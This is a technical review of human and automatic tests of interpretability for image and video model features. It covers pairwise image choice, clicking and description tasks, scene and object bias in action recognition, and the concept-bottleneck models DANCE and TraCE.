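Estimating an accuracy of about 72% to within five percentage points takes roughly 310 answers. With ten examples and eight-second clips, this means more than eight hours of viewing for one category. Sixty answers per category are enough for a first pass through many categories, though some will pass by luck. If 100 categories were meaningless and everyone guessed, raters would probably still get at least 39 of 60 answers right for one or two of them, which is enough to put the whole interval above 50%. Any category that matters should therefore be tested again with new clips and new raters.

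## Testing whether people can locate and name a feature

Tests for features differ slightly from tests for clusters, because a clip either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, while a feature responds more or less strongly, and often to only part of a picture. Researchers have asked people which of two images activates a feature more, where in an image the feature responds, and what it responds to. All the results so far come from still images.

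### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test in which people see examples that activate a neuron strongly and examples that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Participants saw nine examples of each kind. Each "neuron" was a channel in InceptionV1, with its values averaged over the whole image.

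The team tested whether synthetic images help people understand a neuron. An algorithm makes these images by adjusting the pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible, and researchers had often used them as explanations. The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with ordinary photographs. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any examples they scored close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't.

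People could often choose the right image with only a rough idea of what a neuron responded to, because the new images came from the two extremes of a collection of 50,000 photographs. The score of 92% therefore doesn't show that they understood almost every neuron. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with nine models and 767 neurons. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every model. None of the models did better than InceptionV1, the oldest.

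The team then ran a harder version of the test on two of the models, replacing the most extreme images with a pair from the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses and the corresponding point at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply, even though these responses are still far from typical. Neurons that were easy in the original test didn't necessarily stay easy. People may recognise the images that activate a neuron most without understanding how it responds to other images.

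### Succeeding by elimination

Some participants in the original experiment said that when one of the new images clearly belonged with the weakly activating examples, they picked the other one. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn. If one of the new images shows corn, the other must be the answer, even if participants can't tell what it has in common with the strongly activating images.

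This shortcut probably explains why people scored above 50% in the control experiment with uninformative examples. The 95% confidence interval was 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32 (46 people), so the two baselines seem to differ.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above this baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
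| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, but another reasonable correction makes the two models practically equal. A model can gain at most 40 points from a baseline of 60%, and at most 46.4 from a baseline of 53.6%. The last row of the table divides each gain by this maximum. The reversal is also statistically uncertain, because the gap of 3.4 points has a margin of error of about three points from the baselines alone, and the original scores have errors of their own. The experiment is good evidence that raw scores from this test aren't comparable between models, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

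### Do tests with only positive examples have the same problem?

Leaving out the weakly activating examples removes this shortcut but also makes the test harder. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people scored 73% when they saw only one strongly activating photograph, and 91% when they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. Having more examples and including weakly activating ones both seemed to help, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from elimination and how much from a better understanding of the neuron.

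Laina and colleagues' cluster tests also showed only members of the category, so participants couldn't learn from the examples what the category excluded. People might still do better than 50% for other reasons. For example, the members of a cluster might usually be sharper photographs than the alternatives.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people nine images that strongly activated a neuron, then two copies of a new image, each with a square covering a different part. One square was where it lowered the neuron's response most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy they thought would still activate the neuron strongly.

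People who saw no examples scored 60%, and those who saw examples scored between 66% and 68%, depending on the type. The examples added only six to eight percentage points to what people could guess from the new image. The researchers calculated that always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered a plainer area, such as blue sky.

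So a test with only positive examples can have a baseline above 50% too, particularly if it asks about location.

### Clicking on a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. They also tested SAE features instead of neurons. In both tasks, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, nine heatmaps showing where the feature responded in those images, and a synthetic image.

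The first task measures localizability. Participants see a new image and click where they expect the feature to respond. A method called RISE makes a heatmap of the image by repeatedly covering random parts of it and recording how the feature's strength changes. The score depends on how the heatmap's value at the clicked point compares with its values elsewhere.

Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one. This share alone would be hard to compare between features, because some respond in one small spot and others across half the image. The researchers therefore also calculate p_μ, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean. The score s is:

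s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (p_μ − p) ÷ p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) ÷ (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose the mean is at the 70th percentile and someone clicks on a point at the 91st. That click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.85. A click at the 35th percentile would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 0.25. The best possible click scores 1, and a click on a point with an average response scores 0.5.

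Colin and colleagues call this normalization "chance-anchored", but random clicks would not generally average 0.5. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would score 0.75 on average, giving an overall average of 0.40. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks would average 0.5 however widely the feature responds. By the formula, this is true only if the mean is at the 50th percentile. For a feature that responds in one small spot, with its mean at the 90th percentile, random clicks would average 0.30.

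People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object, such as a dog in the middle of the picture, rather than at random. This would favour models whose features tend to respond to the main object, and training a model to name objects may well produce such features. The researchers report no clicking test with uninformative examples, so we don't know how well people would do without understanding the features.

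### Describing a feature

The other task measures semanticity. Participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the hardest to locate to the easiest, and collected about three descriptions of each.

Plausibility is how well a description fits the examples. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores the description against a small crop around the strongest response in each of the nine images. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of a different feature scored 0.19 on average.

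Scoring descriptions against crops favors precise ones more than scoring them against whole images does. For a feature that responded to a stingray's eyes, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against the whole images. Against the crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

Agreement measures the similarity between independent descriptions of the same feature. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these lists.

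People can do well on both measures and still be wrong. If a feature responds to dog collars and three people write "dog's neck", they agree perfectly. Their description is also plausible, since every crop shows part of a dog's neck. Clicking might not reveal the mistake either, because the collar and the neck are in the same place. To tell which one the feature responds to, researchers would need images of dogs with bare necks or of collars on their own.

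### Results for six image models

The study recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who met its criteria. To be included, participants had to get at least four of six practice questions right, pass all four attention checks and finish in a reasonable time.

ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which people use as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All values in the table except confidence are medians. Localizability is multiplied by 100. The HSIC column gives the scores for the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method.

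| Model | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

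ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The four models are about the same size as ViT-B, so size can't explain the difference. ViT-B's lead was largest over DINOv2 and SigLIP, at about 15 points on localizability.

ViT-B's lead depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. It is 6.4 points ahead of DINOv3 with RISE but only 1.4 points ahead with HSIC, and ViT-S falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP with HSIC. DINOv2 and SigLIP score lowest with both methods. All the scores are lower with HSIC, perhaps partly because the participants had learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps. Neither method shows perfectly where a feature responds.

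The plausibility scores also come from a model, the same version of CLIP that was one of the six models under test. To check whether this affected the rankings, the researchers rescored the descriptions with six other models. ViT-S and ViT-B always took the first two places, and SigLIP always came last. CLIP, however, fell from third with the original scorer to fifth with BLIP, behind both DINO models.

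The choice of images and features may also have biased the results, and these checks can't rule that out. All the images came from ImageNet, and the features were the ones that contributed most to predicting ImageNet labels. Supervised models have learned to separate labelled objects, so their most important features may be easy to find and name in this setting. The foundation models might do better with features that matter for other tasks.

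### Confidence without understanding

DINOv2 had the highest confidence but some of the lowest scores. The differences in confidence were small, but across the six models confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), where 1 is a perfect correlation.

One possible reason is that the examples share something obvious other than what the feature responds to. If all nine images show dogs on grass, someone might confidently write "dogs" for a feature that responds to the grass. The heatmaps should prevent some of these mistakes, but they help less when a feature responds across most of the image.

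For almost all the models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023, participants were right more often when they were very confident, at least when the examples were photographs. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, which may have helped them judge when to trust themselves. Confidence may therefore help identify doubtful answers within a test, but it's a poor way to compare models. If people are confident about a feature but describe it differently, it's worth testing the feature again with new examples.

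### What the easier models have in common

The study also looked for properties that go with higher scores. One was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's response is. If x is the list of the heatmap's n values, locality is:

H = (√n − Σ|x| ÷ √Σx²) ÷ (√n − 1)

Locality measures how concentrated the responses in a heatmap are. In a four-pixel heatmap, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give a locality of 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. Models with higher locality did better, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

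Models also did better if they matched human judgments of broad similarity, for example that two animals are more alike than either is to grass. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.85 with one collection of such judgments and between 0.60 and 0.71 with another, though the lower range is not statistically significant with only six models. Matching people's judgments of fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

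Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three tasks: naming objects, dividing an image into labelled regions and working out which parts belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between localizability and accuracy at naming objects was −0.48, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.93 to 0.54. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing up images was −0.77, so a trade-off between capability and interpretability is still possible.

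The positive correlations have similar problems. For a correlation of 0.91, the confidence interval is about 0.38 to 0.99. The researchers compared 11 properties with three scores, and only the correlation of 0.99 would remain significant after a strict correction for 33 tests. Locality is also measured from the same kind of heatmap that was used to make the examples and score people's clicks. A heatmap with one bright spot shows people exactly where to look, so part of the correlation may reflect how useful the explanations were. Locality's correlation with agreement is the least affected, because the agreement score doesn't use heatmaps, and it is the weakest of the three.

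Zimmermann and colleagues looked for something similar in 2023 by comparing neurons within each model. How much a neuron's response varied across an image hardly predicted how well people did, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.14. The results don't necessarily conflict, because their test used neurons and a choice between two images. But a difference between models doesn't show that the more concentrated features within a model are easier to understand. The newer study's scores for nearly 6,000 features could be used to check this.

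DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. This is encouraging, but the two models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the part of training that promotes local features.

### What a video version would need

Nobody seems to have run either of these tasks with video clips. People would have to show when a feature responds as well as where. They could watch a new clip as often as they liked, then pause it and click on a point in a frame, since clicking while the clip plays would penalise people for slow reactions.

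V-JEPA 2 shows why timing is important. It divides an eight-second clip into 32 time steps with 256 positions each, which makes 8,192 blocks. Suppose a feature responds when a hand closes around a cup, for half a second (two time steps) and across nine positions, or 18 blocks in total. Someone who thinks the feature means "cup" may click on the right place, but if they choose the moment at random, they will hit the response only about 6% of the time.

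A single score would hide what this person got right, so it would be better to score place and time separately:

- For place, take the feature's strongest response at each position over the whole clip, then apply the formula to these 256 values.
- For time, take the strongest response anywhere in the frame at each time step, then apply the formula to these 32 values.

If place and time are scored separately, a person who clicks on the cup three seconds too early would score well on place and badly on time. People also disagree by a fraction of a second about when an action starts, so researchers should smooth the responses slightly over time before scoring. If a feature responds steadily throughout a clip, the time score means little and should be left out.

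The heatmaps are harder to make for video. RISE would have to hide parts of the frame for part of the clip, and the model might respond to a patch that suddenly appears and disappears as if it were movement. Using the feature's strength in each block would take less computation, but transformers pass information between blocks, so a block can respond to something that happened elsewhere. SAE strengths are also mostly zero, so the formula would give wrong clicks an average score instead of a low one. If 99.8% of the blocks are zero, a click on any of them scores 0.5, because the zeros have the same percentile as the mean.

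The test should also include clips in which the feature doesn't respond, with a button for "not in this clip". Otherwise researchers might never notice that someone thinks a feature for picking up a cup responds to any cup. A baseline is just as important, because in footage from body-worn cameras, clicking on the hands in the middle of the frame would probably score well for many features. Researchers could calculate the score for this strategy, and run the test with examples from an unrelated feature to see how people respond when the examples don't help them.

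CLIP is poorly suited to evaluating descriptions because it compares text with still images, so it can't be used to check the direction in "pushing from left to right". Instead, new participants could do the clicking task using each description in place of examples. If they find the right place and moment, the description must contain most of what people need to know.

These tests would take much longer with video than with images. Watching nine eight-second examples once takes 72 seconds. Doing so for each of the 1,677 questions per model that Colin and colleagues planned for their clicking test would take more than 33 hours, not counting the time to watch new clips. Detailed questions can take a long time even with images. In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people took 25 minutes on average to name what two features responded to and then predict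 each feature's strength in different parts of new images. A first video study could use shorter clips and a few hundred features, chosen from a task that depends on movement.

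## Checking whether an action category reflects movement

When swimming and pools always appear together, tests with raters can't show whether a model groups the clips by the movement or by the pool. Researchers have to separate the two, usually by editing the clips. The experiments below all used video, although some models received only one frame of each clip.

### Scenery

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how far the setting gives an action away. They took an image network that had learned to recognise places and trained a simple classifier on its representations to name the 101 actions in UCF101. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, against 1.0% for guessing. They define the scene bias of a collection as:

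B = log(accuracy from scene representations ÷ accuracy from guessing) = log(59.7 ÷ 1.0) = 4.09

A collection without this bias would score 0. The image network's input also included the people and their equipment, so the score reflects more than scenery. But the network identified most of the clips without any information about movement. A cluster can therefore match a UCF101 label very well without reflecting movement, which makes the V-measures of up to 0.95 on this collection less impressive.

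Researchers later looked for the same bias inside the models. *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (Kowal, 2025) presents a framework that uses pairs of clips to estimate how much static and how much dynamic information each layer and unit of a video model encodes.

A more direct test puts the setting and the action in conflict. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used clips of a person doing one action, cut out and placed in the setting of another, such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court. Each model chose from five labels: the person's action, the background's action and three unrelated ones. A model guessing at random would pick each label 20% of the time.

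| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP (one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 (one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B (video-language model) | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B (video-language model) | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Every model predicted the action that matched the background more often than the person's action. The larger InternVL3 model predicted the person's action more often than the smaller one, but made almost as many background errors. Giving InternVL3 more frames increased its correct predictions and reduced its background errors.

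A model's average bias is a poor guide to any one of its categories, because bias varies widely between labels. When CLIP chose from all 400 Kinetics labels, it assigned "presenting weather forecast" to 89% of the clips with that background, regardless of who was in front of it. The figure for "playing clarinet" was zero, presumably because people play the clarinet in many different places.

Rendered clips allow tighter control because the setting can change while the movement stays identical. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) placed a single animated actor in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium. The park consistently made models more likely to predict a few labels, such as golf, regardless of what the actor was doing. The camera angle also affected accuracy, more for some actions than others.

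### Objects

Objects can mislead a model in the same way. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict a verb and an object for each clip, using verb-object pairs that were missing from the training data. For example, the training data might show people opening bottles and closing drawers, but never opening a drawer.

One experiment used a training set in which each verb nearly always came with a particular object. After training on it, a version of CLIP adapted to video recognised objects well in new combinations, but its accuracy on verbs fell below chance. A model that answers with the verb it has learned to expect from the object will be wrong whenever the test pairs that object with a different verb, while random guesses would sometimes be right.

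Ordinary training data has a milder version of this problem. The main collection in the study, drawn from Something-Something v2, has 161 verbs and 248 objects but covers only 12.8% of the possible verb-object pairs. By the end of training, when a leading method, C2C, mislabeled a new combination, it predicted one it had seen in training 63% of the time. It also confused opposites such as folding and unfolding. Its verb representations of a clip and of the same clip played in reverse had a cosine similarity of 0.92.

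Ahn and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training. They pasted objects from one clip into the moving regions of another to create new combinations, penalised similar representations for forward and reversed clips, and penalised confident verb predictions when the frames were out of order. With a CLIP backbone, accuracy on new combinations rose from 30.1% to 33.9%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 46.3% to 45.0%. The first penalty may not suit every verb, since a clip of someone shaking a bottle looks much the same forward or reversed.

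### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A model can also represent movement accurately and still give answers that don't reflect it. For *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made simple clips of one shape moving left, right, up or down, and asked video-language models which way it went. LLaVA-Video-7B chose the right answer from four options 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

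The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the direction from different stages of the model. These were 99.8% accurate on the output of the vision encoder, which turns frames into numbers, and 96.5% accurate after the step that passes those numbers to the language model. They were still about 95% accurate at the position where the model produces its answer. The model didn't connect the direction to the right option, even though the information was present at every stage.

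Training on 100,000 such clips raised accuracy to 99.7% on simple shapes, but only to 61.0% on cut-out photographs of objects moving over real scenes. The direction signal had the same orientation in both cases but was weaker in the complex scenes. When Lee and colleagues strengthened it, accuracy on those scenes rose by 15.5 points, which is good evidence that the weak signal caused many of the errors.

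GPT-4o averaged 43.3% on the synthetic clips and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 53.5%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do much better. For any video model, a classifier that can read "left to right" from a representation shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. A change in the output after an edit would show that.

### Editing the clip

These studies suggest a set of checks that anyone can run on a single category. Suppose that three features all respond to clips of someone opening a kitchen drawer, with an average strength of 4.0. We edit the clips and measure the features again:

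| Version of the clips | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Played backwards | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Frames shuffled | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Person masked | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Kitchen replaced by an office | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Drawer replaced by a box that someone opens | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Feature A responds to the opening movement, feature B to the drawer, and feature C to the kitchen. Raters who saw only the original clips might well have labeled all three "opening a drawer".

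Playing a clip backward is the cleanest of these checks because it changes only the order of the frames. It works for actions that have an opposite, such as opening and closing or pushing left and right. Clapping looks much the same in reverse, so a high score on reversed clips isn't evidence that a clapping feature ignores movement.

Shuffling frames works for more actions, but it makes the picture jump, and a feature may weaken just because the clip looks strange. A category that shouldn't depend on order, such as "kitchen", can serve as a control. If it weakens as much as the action category, the clip's strangeness is probably responsible. V-JEPA 2 encodes frames in pairs, so it would make sense to shuffle whole pairs as well as single frames. Shuffling pairs keeps the small movements within each pair and destroys only the longer sequence.

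Masking a person can still leave their movement visible. Choi and colleagues covered each person with a rectangle in the average colour of the frame. If a model still detects a category in the masked video, the category probably depends on something other than the person's body. But the rectangle moves with the person, so it still shows the direction and speed of someone walking across the frame. A fixed mask over everywhere the person goes would remove that clue, but it would also hide more of the scene.

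Masking the background removes information that people would also use. A tennis court, for example, is reasonable evidence of tennis. When Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on cut-out people alone, its background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on 50 ordinary Kinetics labels dropped from 49.9% to 23.5%. The goal is to find out what the category depends on, and some dependence on the setting may be harmless if the model will only be used where that setting is reliable.

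Replacing the background of a video leaves visible edges and odd lighting, so a useful control is to move the person to another background of the same type, such as a different kitchen. If the feature's response weakens there too, the editing is a likelier cause than the scenery. Videos of mimed actions need no editing. When people mimed actions without the usual setting, InternVL3-78B chose the correct label from five options 66.6% of the time, so it can evidently recognize many actions from the body alone.

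Researchers can change the object by filming the same movement with different things, or by choosing test clips whose objects never appeared in training. This is easier with Something-Something v2 than with most video datasets, because its labels use the word "something" in place of the object's name.

### Concept bottlenecks

The checks above test a category after training. A concept bottleneck instead builds the categories into the model. Its final decision has to go through a layer of categories that people are meant to understand, and in the simplest version it takes two steps:

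z = W_C x

ŷ = softmax(W_A z)

Here x is the backbone's representation of the clip, z holds one score for each concept, and ŷ gives the probability of each action. W_C and W_A are tables of weights. A concept's contribution to an action is its score multiplied by its weight for that action. Softmax turns the actions' totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Concept | Score in this clip | Weight for "pushing from right to left" | Weight for "opening a bottle" |
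|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward movement | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Bottle cap | 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Table | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 2.90 | 3.35 |

In this invented example, the model predicts "opening a bottle", and the table shows that the bottle cap score causes this prediction. Setting that score to zero reduces the second total to 0.20 and changes the prediction to "pushing from right to left". Lee and colleagues corrected a real error of this kind in their TraCE model by removing the concept "bottle cap".

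The original concept bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in each example. In label-free versions, a language model generates the concepts and a vision-language model scores how well each one fits each clip. This works reasonably well for objects and places. Movements, such as a golf swing, are harder to describe in words, so researchers have looked for ways to show them instead.

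### DANCE

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DANCE, which has separate concepts for movements, objects and scenes. To find the movement concepts, DANCE selects short stretches of each training clip around key frames and uses existing software to locate the person's joints in every frame. It then clusters these pose sequences, and each cluster becomes a concept, which people see as a moving stick figure. For the other concepts, GPT-4o listed objects and scenes that typically go with each action name.

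The researchers kept the backbone frozen and trained the concept layer, then trained a classifier with few non-zero weights. Compared with the same backbone without a bottleneck, this model was slightly more accurate on KTH (91.1% against 89.7%) and Penn Action (98.1% against 97.8%), but less accurate on UCF101 (87.5% against 88.4%) and HAA-100, a collection of more specific actions (70.7% against 73.5%).

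In the first of two user studies, people saw a clip with two explanations and chose the one that better helped them understand the prediction. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three alternatives, including VTCD. In the second, people saw six clips that activated a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept matched the movement. The pose concepts averaged 4.3, compared with 3.4 for concepts defined by experts and 2.3 for phrases from GPT-4o.

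Lee and colleagues also reversed a clip of someone bowing. The prediction changed to "burpee", and the main concepts showed a person standing up. Reversing a clip is the right kind of check, but this is a single example.

In a test with altered backgrounds, a suitable movement concept was active for "volleyball spiking", but the classifier gave it a weight of zero. As with the direction of moving shapes, the model had the information but didn't use it. Raising the concept's weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one.

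Stick figures can't show the movement of objects, such as a ball in flight or a cup sliding across a table. They also show only one person at a time, so a push appears without the person who falls over.

### TraCE

TraCE replaces poses with the paths of moving points, which can belong to a person, an object or both. It finds its movement concepts as follows:

1. An existing program estimates the optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each pixel moves between one frame and the next.
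2. TraCE takes several stretches of 16 frames from each clip and follows points through them by adding up the flow. A point at position p moves to p + F(p) in the next frame, where F is the flow. The path is stored as 15 steps, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, so it consists of 30 numbers.
3. It discards points that start in the background, then keeps the 5% of the remaining paths that cover the most distance.
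4. A clustering algorithm called FINCH groups similar paths from all the training clips. Each cluster becomes a concept. On Chiral SSv2, a part of Something-Something v2 whose 32 labels come in pairs with opposite directions, there were 154.
5. Each training clip receives a score for every concept, equal to the share of its paths in that cluster. If 60 of 100 paths belong to a cluster of rightward movements, the score is 0.6.
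6. A concept layer learns to predict these scores from the frozen backbone, here VideoMAE. A sparse classifier then names the action from the movement concepts and from separate object and scene concepts.

The paths contain only steps, not positions, so a hand moving right at the top of the frame can join the same cluster as a cup moving right at the bottom. Nobody has to name the clusters. TraCE shows a cluster to a person by drawing the cluster's most typical path over a clip.

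The table gives the accuracy of several models with the same backbone, averaged over five training runs. NTU Mutual contains interactions between two people.

| Model | NTU Mutual | Chiral SSv2 | UCF101 | KTH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 99.7% | 86.6% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| TraCE | 97.4% | 84.9% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| DANCE | 97.1% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
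| Language concepts | 96.9% | 77.6% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.0% |

TraCE loses one point on average compared with the unrestricted model, while language concepts lose almost four. Most of the difference comes from Chiral SSv2, where direction matters most. The type of concept hardly matters on UCF101, which is consistent with a model being able to recognise much of that collection from still content.

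Keeping an explanation short enough to read lowers accuracy. When Lee and colleagues limited the Chiral SSv2 classifier to an average of five concepts per label, its accuracy fell to 67.7%. With 25 concepts, it was 83.8%, close to the standard version's 84.2% in the same experiment. Someone who looks at only the top few concepts therefore sees only part of what the accurate model uses.

The names of the concepts may also be unreliable. A version of TraCE with only object and scene concepts still reached 74.6% on Chiral SSv2. If the concept scores reflected only what a still frame shows, the classifier would choose the right label from each pair only about half the time. Unless the objects often reveal the direction of movement, scores with names like "bottle" must also contain information about movement. This is possible because the concept layer computes each score from the whole representation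 of the clip.

The reverse could also happen, because when TraCE classifies a new clip, the movement scores come from the backbone rather than from measured flow. The concept layer could learn to predict upward movement from the sight of a pull-up bar. But on test clips with types of object absent from training, the version with only movement concepts scored 94.4%, compared with 89.5% for the unrestricted model. This suggests that such object cues are not the main explanation.

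### Removing the concepts for one direction

Lee and colleagues tested the concepts' directions more thoroughly than the DANCE study had. They gave each movement concept a fixed direction (left, right, up or down) based on its typical path. The most active concept matched the true direction in 67.5% of 572 test clips, compared with 25% for guessing.

Reversing the clips changed the prediction to the opposite direction 79.2% of the time, ranging from 94.0% for clips of downward movement to 55.8% for clips of upward movement. Nearly all of the five most active concepts also changed, but this is weak evidence that the concepts reflect movement, because two random sets of five would differ just as much. Better evidence is that 80.1% of the new concepts matched the new direction when the prediction was right, compared with only 32.8% when it was wrong.

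They then removed concepts from the model, taking equal numbers from each direction for a given clip so that the comparison was fair:

| Concepts removed | Accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | – |
| Correct direction | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Opposite direction | 82.2% | 3.6% |
| Random, excluding the correct direction | 82.1% | 3.7% |

Removing concepts for the correct direction lowered accuracy by 24.2 points, while removing the others did not lower it. The drop is larger than it may appear, because a model that had lost all information about direction but still recognised everything else could choose the right label in each pair about half the time. This is the strongest evidence so far that a set of learned movement categories both means what it seems to mean and affects a video model's decisions. A similar experiment on questions about videos supported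 the same conclusion, but it used only 28 clips.

Predictions on other collections depended less on particular movement concepts. Removing the five concepts that contributed most changed 48.7% of predictions on Chiral SSv2, 35.1% on KTH, 15.9% on UCF101 and 7.0% on NTU Mutual. Objects and scenes can often be enough to identify the action in UCF101, and several movement concepts may contain the same information in NTU Mutual.

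These results all describe the model with the bottleneck. The researchers trained its concept layer to predict the clusters derived from optical flow, so the unrestricted VideoMAE may reach its answers in another way. TraCE's paths can also mix object movement with camera movement, which would be a serious problem for footage from body-worn cameras.

### What the ratings show

Raters judged how well each concept fitted the four clips that activated it most, and they rated TraCE's path concepts above pose and language concepts. They also usually preferred TraCE's explanations to those of other methods.

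In such comparisons, people may prefer an explanation because the model behind it gave a better answer. A later study with 50 people therefore used only questions about videos that both models had answered correctly. Participants still preferred TraCE in 70.4% of comparisons with language concepts and 85.6% of those with pose concepts.

The fit ratings had a control as well. Raters saw the same clips with a randomly chosen concept of the same type (scores are out of 5):

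| Type of concept | Matching concept | Random concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| Poses (DANCE) | 2.52 | 2.55 | −0.03 |
| Language | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.41 |

People could clearly tell a matching path from a random one but saw no difference for poses, even though pose concepts had averaged 4.3 in the DANCE study a year earlier. Stricter raters are unlikely to explain this, since language concepts scored about 2.3 in both studies. The choice of clips probably mattered more. Some of the new clips came from Something-Something v2, which often shows hands and objects without a whole body, and others showed simple movements whose stick figures look alike. A fit rating therefore depends on the clips as well as the concept, and the 4.2 for paths might not hold on other footage either.

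The three types of concept were also presented to raters in very different ways. TraCE draws a path directly over the part of the clip that activates the concept, so a rater can see at a glance whether the line follows the hand. With a phrase such as "rotating the torso while extending the arm", the rater has to read it, imagine the movement and compare it with the clip. The advantage of paths may therefore come partly from being drawn rather than described. To test this, researchers could draw paths for the language concepts, or have people describe the path concepts in words and test those descriptions.

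People can also give a high rating without understanding the concept well. An arrow pointing right matches any four clips in which something moves right, even if the concept responds only to slow movements or ones that end abruptly. A forced-choice test with new clips, including some that activate the concept weakly, would be more likely to expose the mismatch.

People's preferences are also limited as evidence because people judged how much an explanation helped them without having to use it. For image features, people's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, and the same may be true here. A stricter study could show people a clip, the model's answer and its top three concepts, then ask them to predict the model's answer when the clip runs backwards. TraCE's reversal experiment already provides the model's actual answers for 572 clips. If people predicted these answers better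 with the concepts than without them, they would have learned something about the model from the explanations.

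## Replacing human raters with automatic scores

Testing every feature with people is too expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) say the earlier human tests of 767 neurons cost $12,000 or more, or about $16 per neuron. At that rate, testing the 16,384 features of one SAE for V-JEPA 2 would cost roughly $256,000, and clips take longer to judge than photographs.

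Researchers have therefore developed automatic scores. Some measure how similar a feature's examples are to one another, while others have a model describe the feature in words and then test the description. So far, researchers have checked these scores against human judgments using still images.

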